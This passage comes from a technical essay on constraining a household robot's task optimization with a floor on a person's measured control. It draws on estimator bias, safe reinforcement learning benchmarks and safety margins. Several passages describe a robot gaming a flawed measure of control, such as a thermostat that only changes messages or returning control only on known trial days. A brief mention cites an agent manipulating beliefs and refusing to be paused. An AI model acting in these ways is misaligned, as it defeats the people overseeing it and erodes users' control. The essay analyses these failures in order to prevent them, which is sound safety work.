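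Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the world model, choosing its level of detail or selecting the goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour. They recommend that independent testers look for such faults.

People also change while the robot is serving them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) kept the behaviour of their simulated people fixed to isolate the assistant's effect, but they note that real people may adapt to repeated losses of control.

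In the household, a person who has not cooked for a year may no longer be good at it. Suppose they still decide three matters, including who cooks. That gives eight possible days, and they cook on four of them. If they now succeed on those four only half the time, the sum in the goal-based formula falls from 8 to 4 + 4 × ¼ = 5, or 2.3 bits. A robot using last year's model would still report 3 bits. A person who learned new skills would have more control than the old model showed, but a robot that takes over tasks gives people fewer chances to practise.

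Heitzig and Potham's framework can represent some of this, because it lets people's behaviour depend on what the robot has done before. The designer still has to predict how people will respond.

### Estimators that read low and estimators that read high

Underestimating a person's control does not put them below the floor, but overestimating it can. If the floor is 3 bits, a robot that underestimates control by 0.5 bits leaves the person 3.5 bits and loses 2.5 points, while one that overestimates by 0.5 bits leaves them 2.5 bits and gains 2.5 points. A guaranteed lower bound of 3 bits shows that the person has at least 3, but if 3 is only an upper bound, they could have none.

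Developers can weaken the floor in the same way as the robot's search through plans when they choose an estimator, even if they don't intend to. If they compare several versions and keep the one with the best task score, they will favour the version that overestimates most. With 10 unbiased estimators and independent errors, the highest reading of a given plan is about 0.46 bits too high on average.

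Channel capacity tends to overstate what people can do in practice, because it counts options they have forgotten or often get wrong. Effective empowerment, which *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* bases on actual behaviour, can never exceed channel capacity over the same actions and outcomes. If someone is free to refuse visitors but lets them in nine days out of ten, that choice has a channel capacity of 1 bit but an effective empowerment of only 0.47 bits. A floor on effective empowerment would usually give people with settled habits more protection than the designer intended. However, a robot might raise their effective empowerment by disrupting those habits, since more varied behaviour can increase it without adding any options.

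Neither quantity is easy to estimate from data. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered methods that give a valid lower bound on mutual information with at least 99 percent probability, whatever the underlying distribution. They proved that, from N samples (50 or more), such a method will almost always report a bound of no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

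A sample gives little information about rare events. If an event has a probability of 1/N or less, N samples miss it at least a quarter of the time (for N of 2 or more). A method that must be valid for every distribution therefore has to allow for rare cases that would make the true value small, even when the sample contains none of them.

With 50 samples, the limit is about 18 bits, which is too high to affect the household floor of 3 bits. It would matter for a measure that tried to capture a person's control over every detail of their surroundings, since a guaranteed bound of 100 bits would need roughly 10¹⁴ samples. A short list of important choices is therefore easier to protect with a guarantee than a measure that includes everything. However, the theorem only limits what such methods can report and does not supply a good method for small values.

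McAllester and Stratos propose measuring larger amounts by estimating two entropies (measures of uncertainty) and subtracting one from the other. Both estimates err high, but their difference can err in either direction because either error may be the larger one.

The same difficulty affects a recent estimator for language model agents, which act through tools such as a web browser. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) train two network scores. One predicts later observations from the current observation, and the other also uses the agent's action. The difference between the scores estimates the action's influence. Each score comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. Song and colleagues explain that imperfect training can leave some bias in the estimate. In one test,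 the estimate for invalid attempts to log in to a website averaged −0.094 bits, although the true value cannot be negative.

Song and colleagues also tested the method on text versions of two simple games whose true values they could calculate. Its typical error was between 0.05 and 0.16 bits. A simpler method, which counts how often each exact description leads to another, had typical errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits when the same situation could be described in different words. The household's 0.3 bits is within the range of these errors, but the comparison is loose because the agents in related versions of these games had only about 0.2 to 0.3 bits of empowerment, and nobody has shown how the errors grow in a home where a person has 3 bits or more.

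Some of the errors were systematic. In a simulated customer service task for a shop, weaker models made many different invalid requests and received many different error messages. The estimator counted this variety as influence, so it gave weaker models higher values than stronger ones. In a web browsing test, one model left the test site in 40 percent of its attempts and visited unrelated pages, which also inflated that model's estimate.

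A household robot with a similar estimator could replace a working thermostat with one that displays a different message for each setting but never changes the temperature. The person's measured control would stay the same, but the robot would control the heating.

Another estimator errs high by design. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. They use a language model to calculate how unpredictable a stretch of code is, and show that under certain assumptions this is approximately an upper bound on the programmer's empowerment. Code may be unpredictable because it reflects an important decision, or only because a variable name is arbitrary. An upper bound can be useful for deciding where an assistant should stop writing, but it would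 be a poor basis for a floor because someone below the floor could be measured as above it.

| Measure or estimator | Likely direction of error, as a measure of what the person can reliably do |
|---|---|
| Channel capacity with an accurate model of the world | High if people make mistakes or overlook options |
| Effective empowerment | Low if habits are regular |
| Goal-based measure | High if the list contains trivial goals or the model overstates people's reliability; low if the list omits goals |
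| Valid lower bound on mutual information | Low for the quantity it bounds |
| Difference between two bounds, as in Song and colleagues | Either |
| Unpredictability of text, as in Ellis and colleagues | High |

A lower bound on the wrong quantity can still overestimate a person's control. For instance, a designer might have a valid lower bound on channel capacity, but the person may be unable to use that capacity. The directions of the statistical and conceptual errors both matter, and they may differ.

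### Measuring the chosen plan again

After the robot has chosen a plan, the operator can check for these errors by measuring the person's control again with an estimator that the robot did not use in its search. The second estimate is not subject to the optimizer's curse, because the robot did not select the plan for a high reading on that estimator.

In the earlier example of 100 plans that each leave 2.5 bits, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one passes the robot's own test. If the robot submits a plan that passed, and the second estimator is unbiased with an independent error of 0.3 bits, the plan has only a 4.8 percent chance of passing again.

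Work on sampled constraints uses the same idea. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017) solves a problem using one sample of constraints, then counts how many constraints in a new sample the solution violates. The paper finds that selecting samples at random gives tighter guarantees than discarding samples to improve the objective. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* likewise judges solutions by the fraction of evaluation scenarios in which they meet every constraint.

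The check is much less effective if the robot may keep submitting plans that pass its own test until one also passes the second. Each plan that leaves 2.5 bits has about a 0.23 percent chance of passing both, so at least one of 100 gets through 20 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 gets through 90 percent of the time. The robot is then using the second estimator to search for a plan that passes both tests. Training the robot on the results of failed checks would have a similar effect. An operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep the results out of the robot's training.

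The two estimators' errors also need to have different causes. If half of the error variance is shared, a plan that leaves 2.5 bits and has passed the first test passes the second about 24 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent if the errors are independent. If both estimators use the same list of goals and the same model of the person, a mistake in the list or the model will affect both estimates, and fresh data will not reveal it.

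A single second reading would also reject many acceptable plans, since a plan that leaves exactly 3 bits measures below 3 half the time. Averaging nine independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 bits. If the operator then accepts only plans that average above 2.75 bits, the chance of accepting a plan that leaves 2.5 bits is less than 1 percent, as is the chance of rejecting one that leaves 3 bits.

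The operator can also test the person's control without a learned estimator, by picking one of the eight outcomes at random and asking the person to bring it about. A person who can bring about only five of the eight will succeed in five trials in a row less than 10 percent of the time, and in ten in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The robot must not know which days are trial days, or it could hand back control just for those days.

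## What safe reinforcement learning shows about agents at their limits

So far, the claim that the household robot would hold people at the minimum permitted level of control rests only on arithmetic. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have trained thousands of simulated agents to maximize reward under a limit on unsafe behavior, and their results show how closely real learning systems match the arithmetic.

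### Where trained agents end up

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight tasks from a widely used benchmark. In the four navigation tasks, a small robot moves around a flat arena and incurs a cost for touching certain objects or entering certain areas. In the four velocity tasks, a legged robot runs forward as fast as it can and incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit.

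The agents learned with a Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. Each agent trained for 35 million steps. The table gives average costs over the last 5 percent of training, for ten runs per task and limit.

| Task | Stricter limit | Final cost | Looser limit | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 9.6 | 25 | 19.9 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.1 | 25 | 25.5 |
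| Button | 10 | 7.8 | 25 | 26.7 |
| Push | 10 | 8.9 | 25 | 25.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 24.5 | 400 | 357.8 |
| Walker | 25 | 22.6 | 400 | 381.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 22.3 | 400 | 315.4 |
| Ant | 25 | 27.8 | 400 | 323.5 |

All 16 averages are between 78 and 111 percent of the limit, and four are above it. When the limit rose from 25 to 400, the Hopper's cost rose nearly fifteenfold, so it was not settling at a natural level for the task.

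The Hopper's average reward barely changed, from 1,682.5 under the stricter cost limit to 1,682.9 under the looser one, while the Ant's fell from 3,387 to 2,727. A perfect optimizer could never do worse under a looser limit, because any policy that keeps its cost below 25 also keeps it below 400. These agents were not perfect optimizers, but they still used most of the larger budget. If the minimum level of control were lowered, a household robot that behaved like this would take away more of the person's control and might not run the home any better.

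*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports similar figures for an ordinary Lagrangian method. On nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method's average final costs ranged from 22.0 to 30.5.

Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, and plotted reward against cost. The slope of the curve is the reward an agent gains for each extra unit of permitted cost, which corresponds to the price of control. The slope is roughly constant on the Button task. On the Circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. The Hopper's curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again.

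The number of points the household robot loses for each bit of control it leaves the person can vary in the same way. If the six matters affect the robot's score unequally, as in the earlier example, it loses 1 point by leaving the person a first bit and 12 points by leaving them a sixth bit. An operator who has measured the loss per bit at one floor therefore can't assume that it is the same at another.

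A fixed λ is also an unreliable way to hit a limit. The value that looked best from the curves led to a final cost of 4.8 on the Circle task, where the limit was 25, and 506 on the Ant task, where the limit was 400. This is one reason most Lagrangian methods adjust λ as the agent learns.

### How the penalty rises and falls

The usual adjustment rule is

new λ = old λ + η × (cost − limit)

where η (eta) is a learning rate and λ never goes below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The price rises while the agent is over its limit. It falls while the agent is under the limit, because the method is looking for the lowest price that keeps the cost within bounds.

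In the household, the cost is −E and the limit is −3, so λ changes by η × (3 − E). Suppose that η is 0.5 and the method updates λ once a week. The robot adjusts its plan gradually, changing the person's control by 0.2 bits for every point by which λ differs from 5, the value at which the robot no longer gains by taking control. At the start, the person has 5 bits and λ is exactly 5. These numbers are illustrative too.

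| Week | Person's control | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 bits | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 bits | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 bits | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 bit | 5.1 |
| 15 | 3.4 bits | 8.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 bits | 4.8 |

In the first week, the person has 2 bits of slack, so the rule lowers λ to 4. The robot now loses 4 points for each bit of control it removes but gains 5 from smoother housework, so it starts removing control. While any slack remains, λ keeps falling and the robot removes control faster.

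The person drops below the floor in week 5, when λ is at its lowest. After that, λ rises, but the robot keeps taking control until λ passes 5 in week 10, when the person can bring about only two outcomes. Because the person is still below the floor, λ keeps rising to about 8, and the robot hands control back until the person has 5 bits again, after which the cycle repeats.

The person spends 10 of the 20 weeks below the floor, yet their average control over the whole cycle is 3.0 bits. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, which lets surpluses cancel shortfalls, from hard violation, which adds up only the shortfalls. Even when soft violation is zero, hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of training episodes. In the household, soft violation is close to zero after every cycle, but each cycle's weekly shortfalls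 add about 13 bits to hard violation.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the delay in terms of control engineering. The rule makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. A running total lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it adds up, so λ is lowest as the cost rises past the limit and returns to its starting value only when the violation is largest. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the simulated environments they tried.

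A higher learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter, but at the highest rates λ jumped between extremes and the agents earned less reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that a low initial λ delays the agent's exploration of safe policies.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the penalty, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds when the constrained quantity is rising. In the household example, the proportional term alone is enough to steady the person's control. If the robot's penalty per bit is λ plus 2 × (3 − E), the person's control falls to about 2.5 bits at worst instead of 1, and settles at 3 by about week 15. However, the person loses their spare control sooner, because the proportional term is negative while they have more than 3 bits. As a result, the penalty falls to zero in the first week and the robot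 takes a whole bit instead of 0.2.

The steadier method still reduces the person's control to the minimum permitted level. Stooke and colleagues describe the cost limit as "a setpoint which the system should maintain", much as a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature set on its dial.

Steadier methods don't always perform better. Spoor and colleagues tested one configuration with a proportional term on the Goal task with a limit of 10, and it ended at an average cost of 27.5, compared with 9.1 for the ordinary rule. A case study in the documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, is more favourable to the steadier methods. Across four tasks, with 10 million training steps and at least five runs, the ordinary Lagrangian method pursued high rewards but had large swings in cost, and the version with the extra terms markedly reduced the worst violations.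 A penalty-based method called P3O earned slightly less reward than the ordinary Lagrangian method and exceeded the limit less often.

### Methods that stop short of the limit

Some training methods leave much of the budget unused. Fan and colleagues compared their boundary-seeking algorithm with two others, CRPO and ESPO, on the Goal task. CRPO switches between raising reward and reducing cost according to whether the agent is within its limit. ESPO combines the two aims by comparing the directions in which reward and cost increase. Both settled well inside the limit, while the boundary-seeking algorithm stayed near it and earned the highest reward.

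The task doesn't explain why the other two stopped short, because Spoor and colleagues' agents reached the limit on it with an ordinary Lagrangian method. Fan and colleagues tested only this task and say their results do not imply a general ranking.

The algorithm splits every change to the agent's policy into two components. The first raises reward while leaving cost unchanged, at least for small steps. To find it, the algorithm takes the direction in which reward rises fastest and removes the part that also changes cost. For example, the household robot might clean the rooms in a more efficient order without affecting any of the person's choices.

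The second component moves the cost towards the limit from either side, in proportion to the remaining gap. If the limit were 3 bits and each step closed half the gap, a person with 5 bits would go to 4, then 3.5, then 3.25, while a person with 2 bits would go to 2.5, then 2.75.

Fan and colleagues prove that with exact measurements, smooth changes and suitable step sizes, the gap shrinks to zero even if the agent gains nothing by closing it. In the earlier household, the person handles four matters better than the robot does, and the robot's best plan leaves them 4 bits. An ordinary Lagrangian method would lower λ to zero and could then leave the person with 4 bits. If control varied smoothly enough for the proof to apply, the boundary-seeking algorithm would continue to 3 bits, even though the robot would lose 5 points. The algorithm suits problems in which the limit is known to be binding.

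The algorithm also has to estimate the gap. Fan and colleagues do this with a network that predicts future costs, corrected using the costs of recent episodes, and they do not claim that the estimate is unbiased in general. If a household robot used the same method, any overestimate of the person's control would again leave that person below the permitted minimum.

To compare algorithms, Fan and colleagues measure the distance between an agent's cost and its limit, and treat a smaller distance as fuller use of the budget. They believe earlier work had not reported this figure. In the household, a robot that left the person with 5 bits would have a distance of 2, and one that left them with 3 bits would have a perfect score of 0. The measure would also rate 2.5 bits and 3.5 bits equally, although 2.5 is below the minimum.

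Belouadah and colleagues address a different problem, the slow recovery of Lagrangian methods after a violation. Their algorithm, CSPO, estimates the shortest step back to the limit by dividing the violation by the rate at which cost changes with the policy. If the cost is 10 units too high and falls by 5 for each unit of movement, the estimated distance is 2. If it falls by only 1, the distance is 10. The algorithm adds a correction for a fraction of that distance, 85 percent in the running tasks and 30 percent in the navigation tasks.

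The correction disappears as soon as the agent is back within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues chose this design so that the original problem keeps the same solutions. A household robot trained this way would help a person at 2.5 bits get back to 3 but would have no reason to go further.

The cost limit was 25, and CSPO's final costs were between 23.4 and 24.5 on five of the nine tasks. On the other four they were 18.0, 15.5, 7.1 and 4.8. Low costs did not always come with low rewards. On the Hopper task, CSPO got a reward of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while the ordinary Lagrangian method got 607 at a cost of 22.6, although the Lagrangian method's results varied widely between runs.

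This is consistent with the boundary optimality theorem, which applies only to the best permitted policy and places it at the limit. A poorly trained agent may stop inside the limit, overshoot it, or reach it without earning much reward. Fan and colleagues designed their algorithm to remove the slack that weaker training methods leave.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A cost budget is meant to be used up. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's parts as one example of a cost. An owner who accepts a certain amount of wear gains little if the robot causes less. Spoor and colleagues cite earlier work for the general view that improving a system beyond a safety threshold doesn't make it any safer. By contrast, a person with 5 bits of control has more freedom than someone with 3, even though both meet the minimum.

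The difference matters more for judging the robot's behaviour than for predicting it. An agent uses up its budget because doing so raises its reward, whatever the budget stands for. But the benchmark results may exaggerate how closely a household robot would approach its floor, because researchers who regard unused budget as waste tend to develop and publish algorithms that use it. Developers who valued leaving some budget unused might choose different algorithms.

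A second difference is that nobody can count a person's control the way a simulator counts a robot's contacts with hazards. The simulator records every contact, so the count for each episode is exact, although researchers must estimate the average from a sample of episodes. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to estimate the most influence an agent could have.

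They approximate this maximum with a fixed number of skills, or ways of behaving. That number limits the result, so eight skills could never give more than 3 bits. They also have to add random noise to the agent's actions. Otherwise, in a world without chance, the measure would treat two courses of action as completely different even if they led to almost identical places. A thermostat with settings a hundredth of a degree apart could then appear to give a person plenty of control. A designer who used this method to set a floor would have to choose the number of skills and the amount of noise, and both choices would change the number of bits.

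In the environments that Stooke and colleagues used, a collision in one episode also does not make the next one harder, because each episode ends after 1,000 steps and the next begins with hazards in new random positions. A person who spends ten weeks below the minimum level of control, however, may lose skills, habits or friendships.

Lasting losses would also disable the mechanism that corrects violations. In the 20-week example, the person regains control because the robot can return what it took. If it cannot, the person stays at 1 bit while λ keeps rising, and no penalty can restore the other outcomes.

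Developers can avoid some of this harm by training the robot in simulation, where overshoots hurt nobody, and fixing its policy before it enters a home. The final policy's distance from the floor would still depend on how well the simulated person resembled the real one, and results also vary between training runs. In Spoor and colleagues' Hopper runs with a limit of 25, the average final cost was 24.5 with a standard deviation of 6.2, so some of the ten agents probably ended above the limit.

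### The state of direct evidence

No published experiment appears to have given a task-optimizing agent a hard floor on a person's empowerment. Two searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found none, but did not cover older papers or the wider web. The claim that such an agent would hold people at the floor therefore rests on theory and on the analogy with cost limits.

Heitzig and Potham reported the closest experiment in 2025, a small one in a gridworld, which is a simulated environment made of squares. Their agent learned to increase human power, so it had no reason to reduce it to a minimum. They concluded that such systems might be a safer alternative to those that maximize an external reward, and they called for thorough independent testing. They also listed possible side effects, such as manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused.

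Heitzig and Potham's 2026 work is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation and experiments to a companion paper. Its robot has no task score, so the conflict between task performance and human control that makes a minimum binding cannot arise.

Other recent experiments concern an agent's own empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach situations from which they could carry out many skills, and the agents learned to build a house in Crafter, a survival game. Garg and colleagues use empowerment to help agents decide where to explore. This work may lead to better estimators of empowerment, but it does not show how an agent behaves when somebody else's control limits its task.

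For a first test, researchers could place a simulated person in a gridworld small enough to calculate the person's control exactly, and train a robot on a task that goes better when the person decides less. They could then vary the minimum level of control and record how much the person keeps under several training methods. If the person usually kept more than the minimum even under the best of those methods, the analogy with cost limits would be in doubt. The experiment would separate the effect of optimization from that of measurement errors, though it would not show how real people respond to losing control.

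## Margins that aim above the floor

A margin is an amount the designer adds to the floor so that ordinary measurement errors do not carry the person below the level that matters. The level that matters in the household is still 3 bits, but the robot must now find plans that appear to leave the person somewhat more. It may accept a plan only if

estimated control − k × σ ≥ F

The margin is kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and k is a number the designer chooses. The robot still loses 5 points for every bit it leaves the person, so it picks a plan whose estimate is exactly F + kσ, where F is the floor. The margin lowers the robot's score by 5kσ.

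### How large the margin has to be

When the robot measures one plan and makes one decision, the person falls below 3 bits only if the estimate is too high by more than the margin. A normally distributed error is more than 1.645 standard deviations too high 5 percent of the time, so a designer who accepts a 5 percent risk sets k to 1.645. With the earlier illustrative error of 0.3 bits, this makes the margin 0.49 bits and lowers the best score from 85 to 82.5.

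A robot that measures every week, and cannot give back what it has taken, has 52 chances a year to make an error larger than the margin. To keep the yearly risk at 5 percent, the designer must keep each week's risk to about 0.1 percent. That requires a k of 3.09 and a margin of 0.93 bits, with a loss of 4.6 points. With this margin, the person has about 3.2 bits on average after a year of the downward ratchet, compared with 2.3 without a margin.

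Dividing the permitted risk evenly among the weeks is safe even if the errors are related, because the chance that something goes wrong in at least one week is never more than the sum of the weekly chances. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) similarly splits a requirement that a chemical process meet several limits at once into a separate requirement for each limit.

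The 0.49-bit margin also depends on plans slightly below the floor being no more common than plans slightly above it. Suppose instead, as in an earlier example, that the true levels of control under the available plans average 2 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan estimated at 3.49 bits is then below the floor 35 percent of the time. The designer would need a margin of 0.94 bits to reduce that to 5 percent, even for a single decision.

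### Why a harder search needs a larger margin

When a robot compares many plans, the margin has to cover the largest error among them. The table gives the margin that keeps the chance of accepting any forbidden plan at 5 percent. It assumes the worst case, in which every plan leaves the person with just under 3 bits and the plans' errors are independent.

| Plans compared | k | Margin | Task score lost |
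|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.49 bits | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.57 | 0.77 bits | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.98 bits | 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 1.17 bits | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 4.41 | 1.32 bits | 6.6 points |
| 100,000 | 4.89 | 1.47 bits | 7.3 points |

Beyond 1,000 plans, each tenfold increase in the search adds only about 0.15 bits. But a margin chosen for a slow robot may be too small if somebody later installs a faster processor. With a margin of 0.49 bits, a plan that leaves the person only 2.5 bits passes about once in 2,000 tries. If the robot compares 10 such plans, the chance that one passes is about half a percent. If it compares 10,000, the chance is 99 percent, and the robot will prefer a plan that passes because it scores 87.5.

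Repeated searches need an even larger margin. A robot that compares 10,000 plans every week for a year needs a margin of about 1.56 bits and loses 7.8 points as a result.

Real plans for the same household resemble each other, so they will share some of their error. If every plan had exactly the same error, a margin of 0.49 bits would be enough for any number of plans. The right margin for 10,000 plans is therefore between 0.49 and 1.32 bits, and a designer cannot narrow that range without knowing how closely the errors are related.

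### Fixed margins and margins that follow the uncertainty

The simplest margin is the same for every plan, but it works badly if the robot's estimates are much more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose its error is 0.1 bits for a routine it has run for months and 0.6 bits for one it has never tried. A fixed margin of 0.49 bits is three times what the familiar routine needs to keep the risk of falling below the floor at 5 percent, and the robot loses 1.6 points unnecessarily. The same margin is too small for the new routine, and the person would end up below the floor about 20 percent of the time.

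A margin of k × σ adjusts to each plan. At k = 1.645, the familiar routine needs a margin of 0.16 bits and the new one needs 0.99. This gives the robot a reason to prefer plans it understands, which seems desirable.

However, a scaled margin also rewards the robot for choosing plans whose uncertainty it has underestimated, and a wide search will tend to find such plans. If the robot estimates its error on a plan at 0.1 bits when it is really 0.3, it applies a margin of 0.16 bits, and the person is below the floor 29 percent of the time.

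Designers often estimate σ by training several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ in situations that are rare in the data, but they can also all be wrong in the same way. If all the networks overestimated the person's reliability, as in the earlier example with an error of 0.5 bits, that error would cancel a 0.49-bit margin and leave the person below the floor about half the time.

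### Back-off in process control

Chemical engineers call this kind of margin a back-off. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) combined back-offs with reinforcement learning in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a natural food colouring. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate to try to end each batch with as much product as possible, while keeping the nitrate concentration under one limit and the ratio of product to biomass under another. They required at least 99 percent of batches to stay within both limits throughout, and they wanted 99 percent confidence that this was so. With 1,000 simulated batches, that means at most two can break a limit.

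They first trained the controller with no back-off and simulated many batches under randomly varied conditions. For each limit at each moment in the batch, they used the gap between the average value and a high percentile as a first guess at the back-off. They then scaled the back-offs up or down, retrained the controller and simulated it again, until its proven compliance was as close as possible to 99 percent. This took no more than 13 rounds. Retraining is necessary because a controller that aims at a new line behaves differently and deviates from that line by different amounts.

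Without back-offs, almost half the simulated batches broke a limit. With them, the controller met the 99 percent target, and the product's final concentration fell about 2 percent, from 0.167 to 0.163.

Elsewhere, the loss may not be small. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) describes a general trade-off in which large back-offs keep the system within its limits but reduce performance, while smaller ones may let it exceed them. It therefore looks for the smallest sufficient back-off.

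This kind of tuning depends on a simulator that outputs the true concentrations, so that engineers can count violations. Developers of a household robot could do the same with a simulated person, but the margin would cover only the errors they had thought to simulate.

### What theory guarantees

A robot may also have to learn how the household works while serving the person. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove that a margin can prevent violations even during learning. In their setting, an agent acts in episodes of H steps. At the start, it does not know the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions, but it knows one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost c⁰ is below the limit τ.

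The agent adds a margin to its estimate of each cost. The margin for an action in a given state shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it there. The agent uses only the safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, margins included, falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost, margins included, is within τ, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. The optimism encourages it to try actions it knows little about.

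The designer can make the probability that the agent ever uses a policy that exceeds the limit as close to zero as they like. In exchange, the agent earns less reward than one that knew the best permitted policy from the start. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes roughly double the total loss and halve the average loss per episode.

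The bound on the loss also depends on the safe policy's slack, τ − c⁰. Liu and colleagues show that tightening the limit by ε reduces the reward per episode by at most ε × H / (τ − c⁰), where H is the most reward an episode can give. In the household example, the best plan at the floor scores 85, and a known safe plan leaves the person 5 bits and scores 75. To raise average control by half a bit, the robot can use the safe plan on a quarter of the days, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. If the only known safe plan left 3.5 bits and also scored 75, the robot might have to use it every day, which would lower the score by 10 points.

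This reasoning relies on control being an average over days. The hidden coin toss example showed that Heitzig and Potham's measure does not always behave like an average.

The guarantee also applies only to the expected cost of each policy, so the cost of a single episode can still exceed τ. It assumes that errors in the observed costs average out to zero, which would be false for a robot that consistently overrated the person's control. The theorem shows that a margin can work in principle, but its formula would be of little use for setting one in a home because the margins it gives are so large. For a home with 64 states, 10 possible actions and 24 hourly decisions, the robot would have to try the same action in the same situation several billion times before the margin fell to a tenth of the largest possible cost.

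If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is, Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violation. Their second algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. Most of the danger lies in the early episodes. The total measures only soft violation, which means later surpluses can cancel early shortfalls.

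Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, study how quickly such a margin should shrink when an agent runs continuously. Their margin is proportional to √(ln t / t) after t steps, so it falls to about a seventh of its size between step 100 and step 10,000. If it shrinks too fast, they can no longer rule out violations, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent gives up reward it could safely have earned. They note that even an algorithm with "zero" violations in this sense can break its limits while first learning.

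### Limits on the worst cases

Adding a margin to an average floor does not rule out days with very little control. If the person has 4 bits of control on nine days out of ten and half a bit on the tenth, they average 3.65 bits, which is enough to meet a floor of 3 bits plus a margin of 0.49.

A designer can instead set the floor on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst share of cases. In this example, CVaR over the worst tenth of days is half a bit, so a floor of 3 bits would rule the plan out.

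*GIN* (2022) describes one such algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic, which treats an agent's future cost as normally distributed, estimates the mean and variance, and calculates CVaR from them. For the worst tenth of outcomes, CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. If the designer applied the same formula to measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the margin would be 0.53 bits, slightly more than the margin for a 5 percent risk of any shortfall.

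The normal distribution can be a poor fit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes is 100, but the formula gives only about 63.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) identifies a further weakness in worst-case soft actor-critic, which sets its penalty from its own risk estimate. If it underestimates the worst cases early in training, the penalty stays too small and violations follow. The paper instead sets the penalty from the costs of completed episodes. This is harder to do for a person's control, because a completed day shows what the person did but little about what else they could have done.

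Tetteh and Fleming measured how high costs get in the worst episodes for agents trained with limits on average cost. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each trained agent for 100 episodes. In the worst tenth of episodes, costs were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On a separate object-pushing task, one method had an average cost of 20, within the limit, but averaged 204 in its worst tenth of episodes.

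Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on the navigation tasks, including penalties based on CVaR, but none solved the problem. As the penalties rose, the agents' reward fell nearly to zero, while the cost of their worst episodes stayed far above the limit.

Results were better with simulated running robots. Several methods kept the worst tenth of outcomes within the limit without losing much reward. In single training runs, an ordinary Lagrangian method also did this when given a margin, in the form of a cost limit lower than the real one. Worst-case soft actor-critic succeeded on two of the four running tasks.

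Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often an agent can be both safe and successful. Such episodes were frequent in the running tasks and rare or absent in the navigation tasks. They present this as an association only, since worst cases were controllable in all the running tasks and in none of the navigation tasks. If the same holds in a home, a margin will protect the person with little harm to the housework when the robot can do the work well and still leave them in control every day. If the robot can do the work well only by taking over now and then, a tighter limit may ruin the housework before it improves the person's worst days.

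### A margin in use: DeepMind's cooling controller

A system that cooled real buildings used the margin rule almost exactly as written above. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. The two test sites were a university and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

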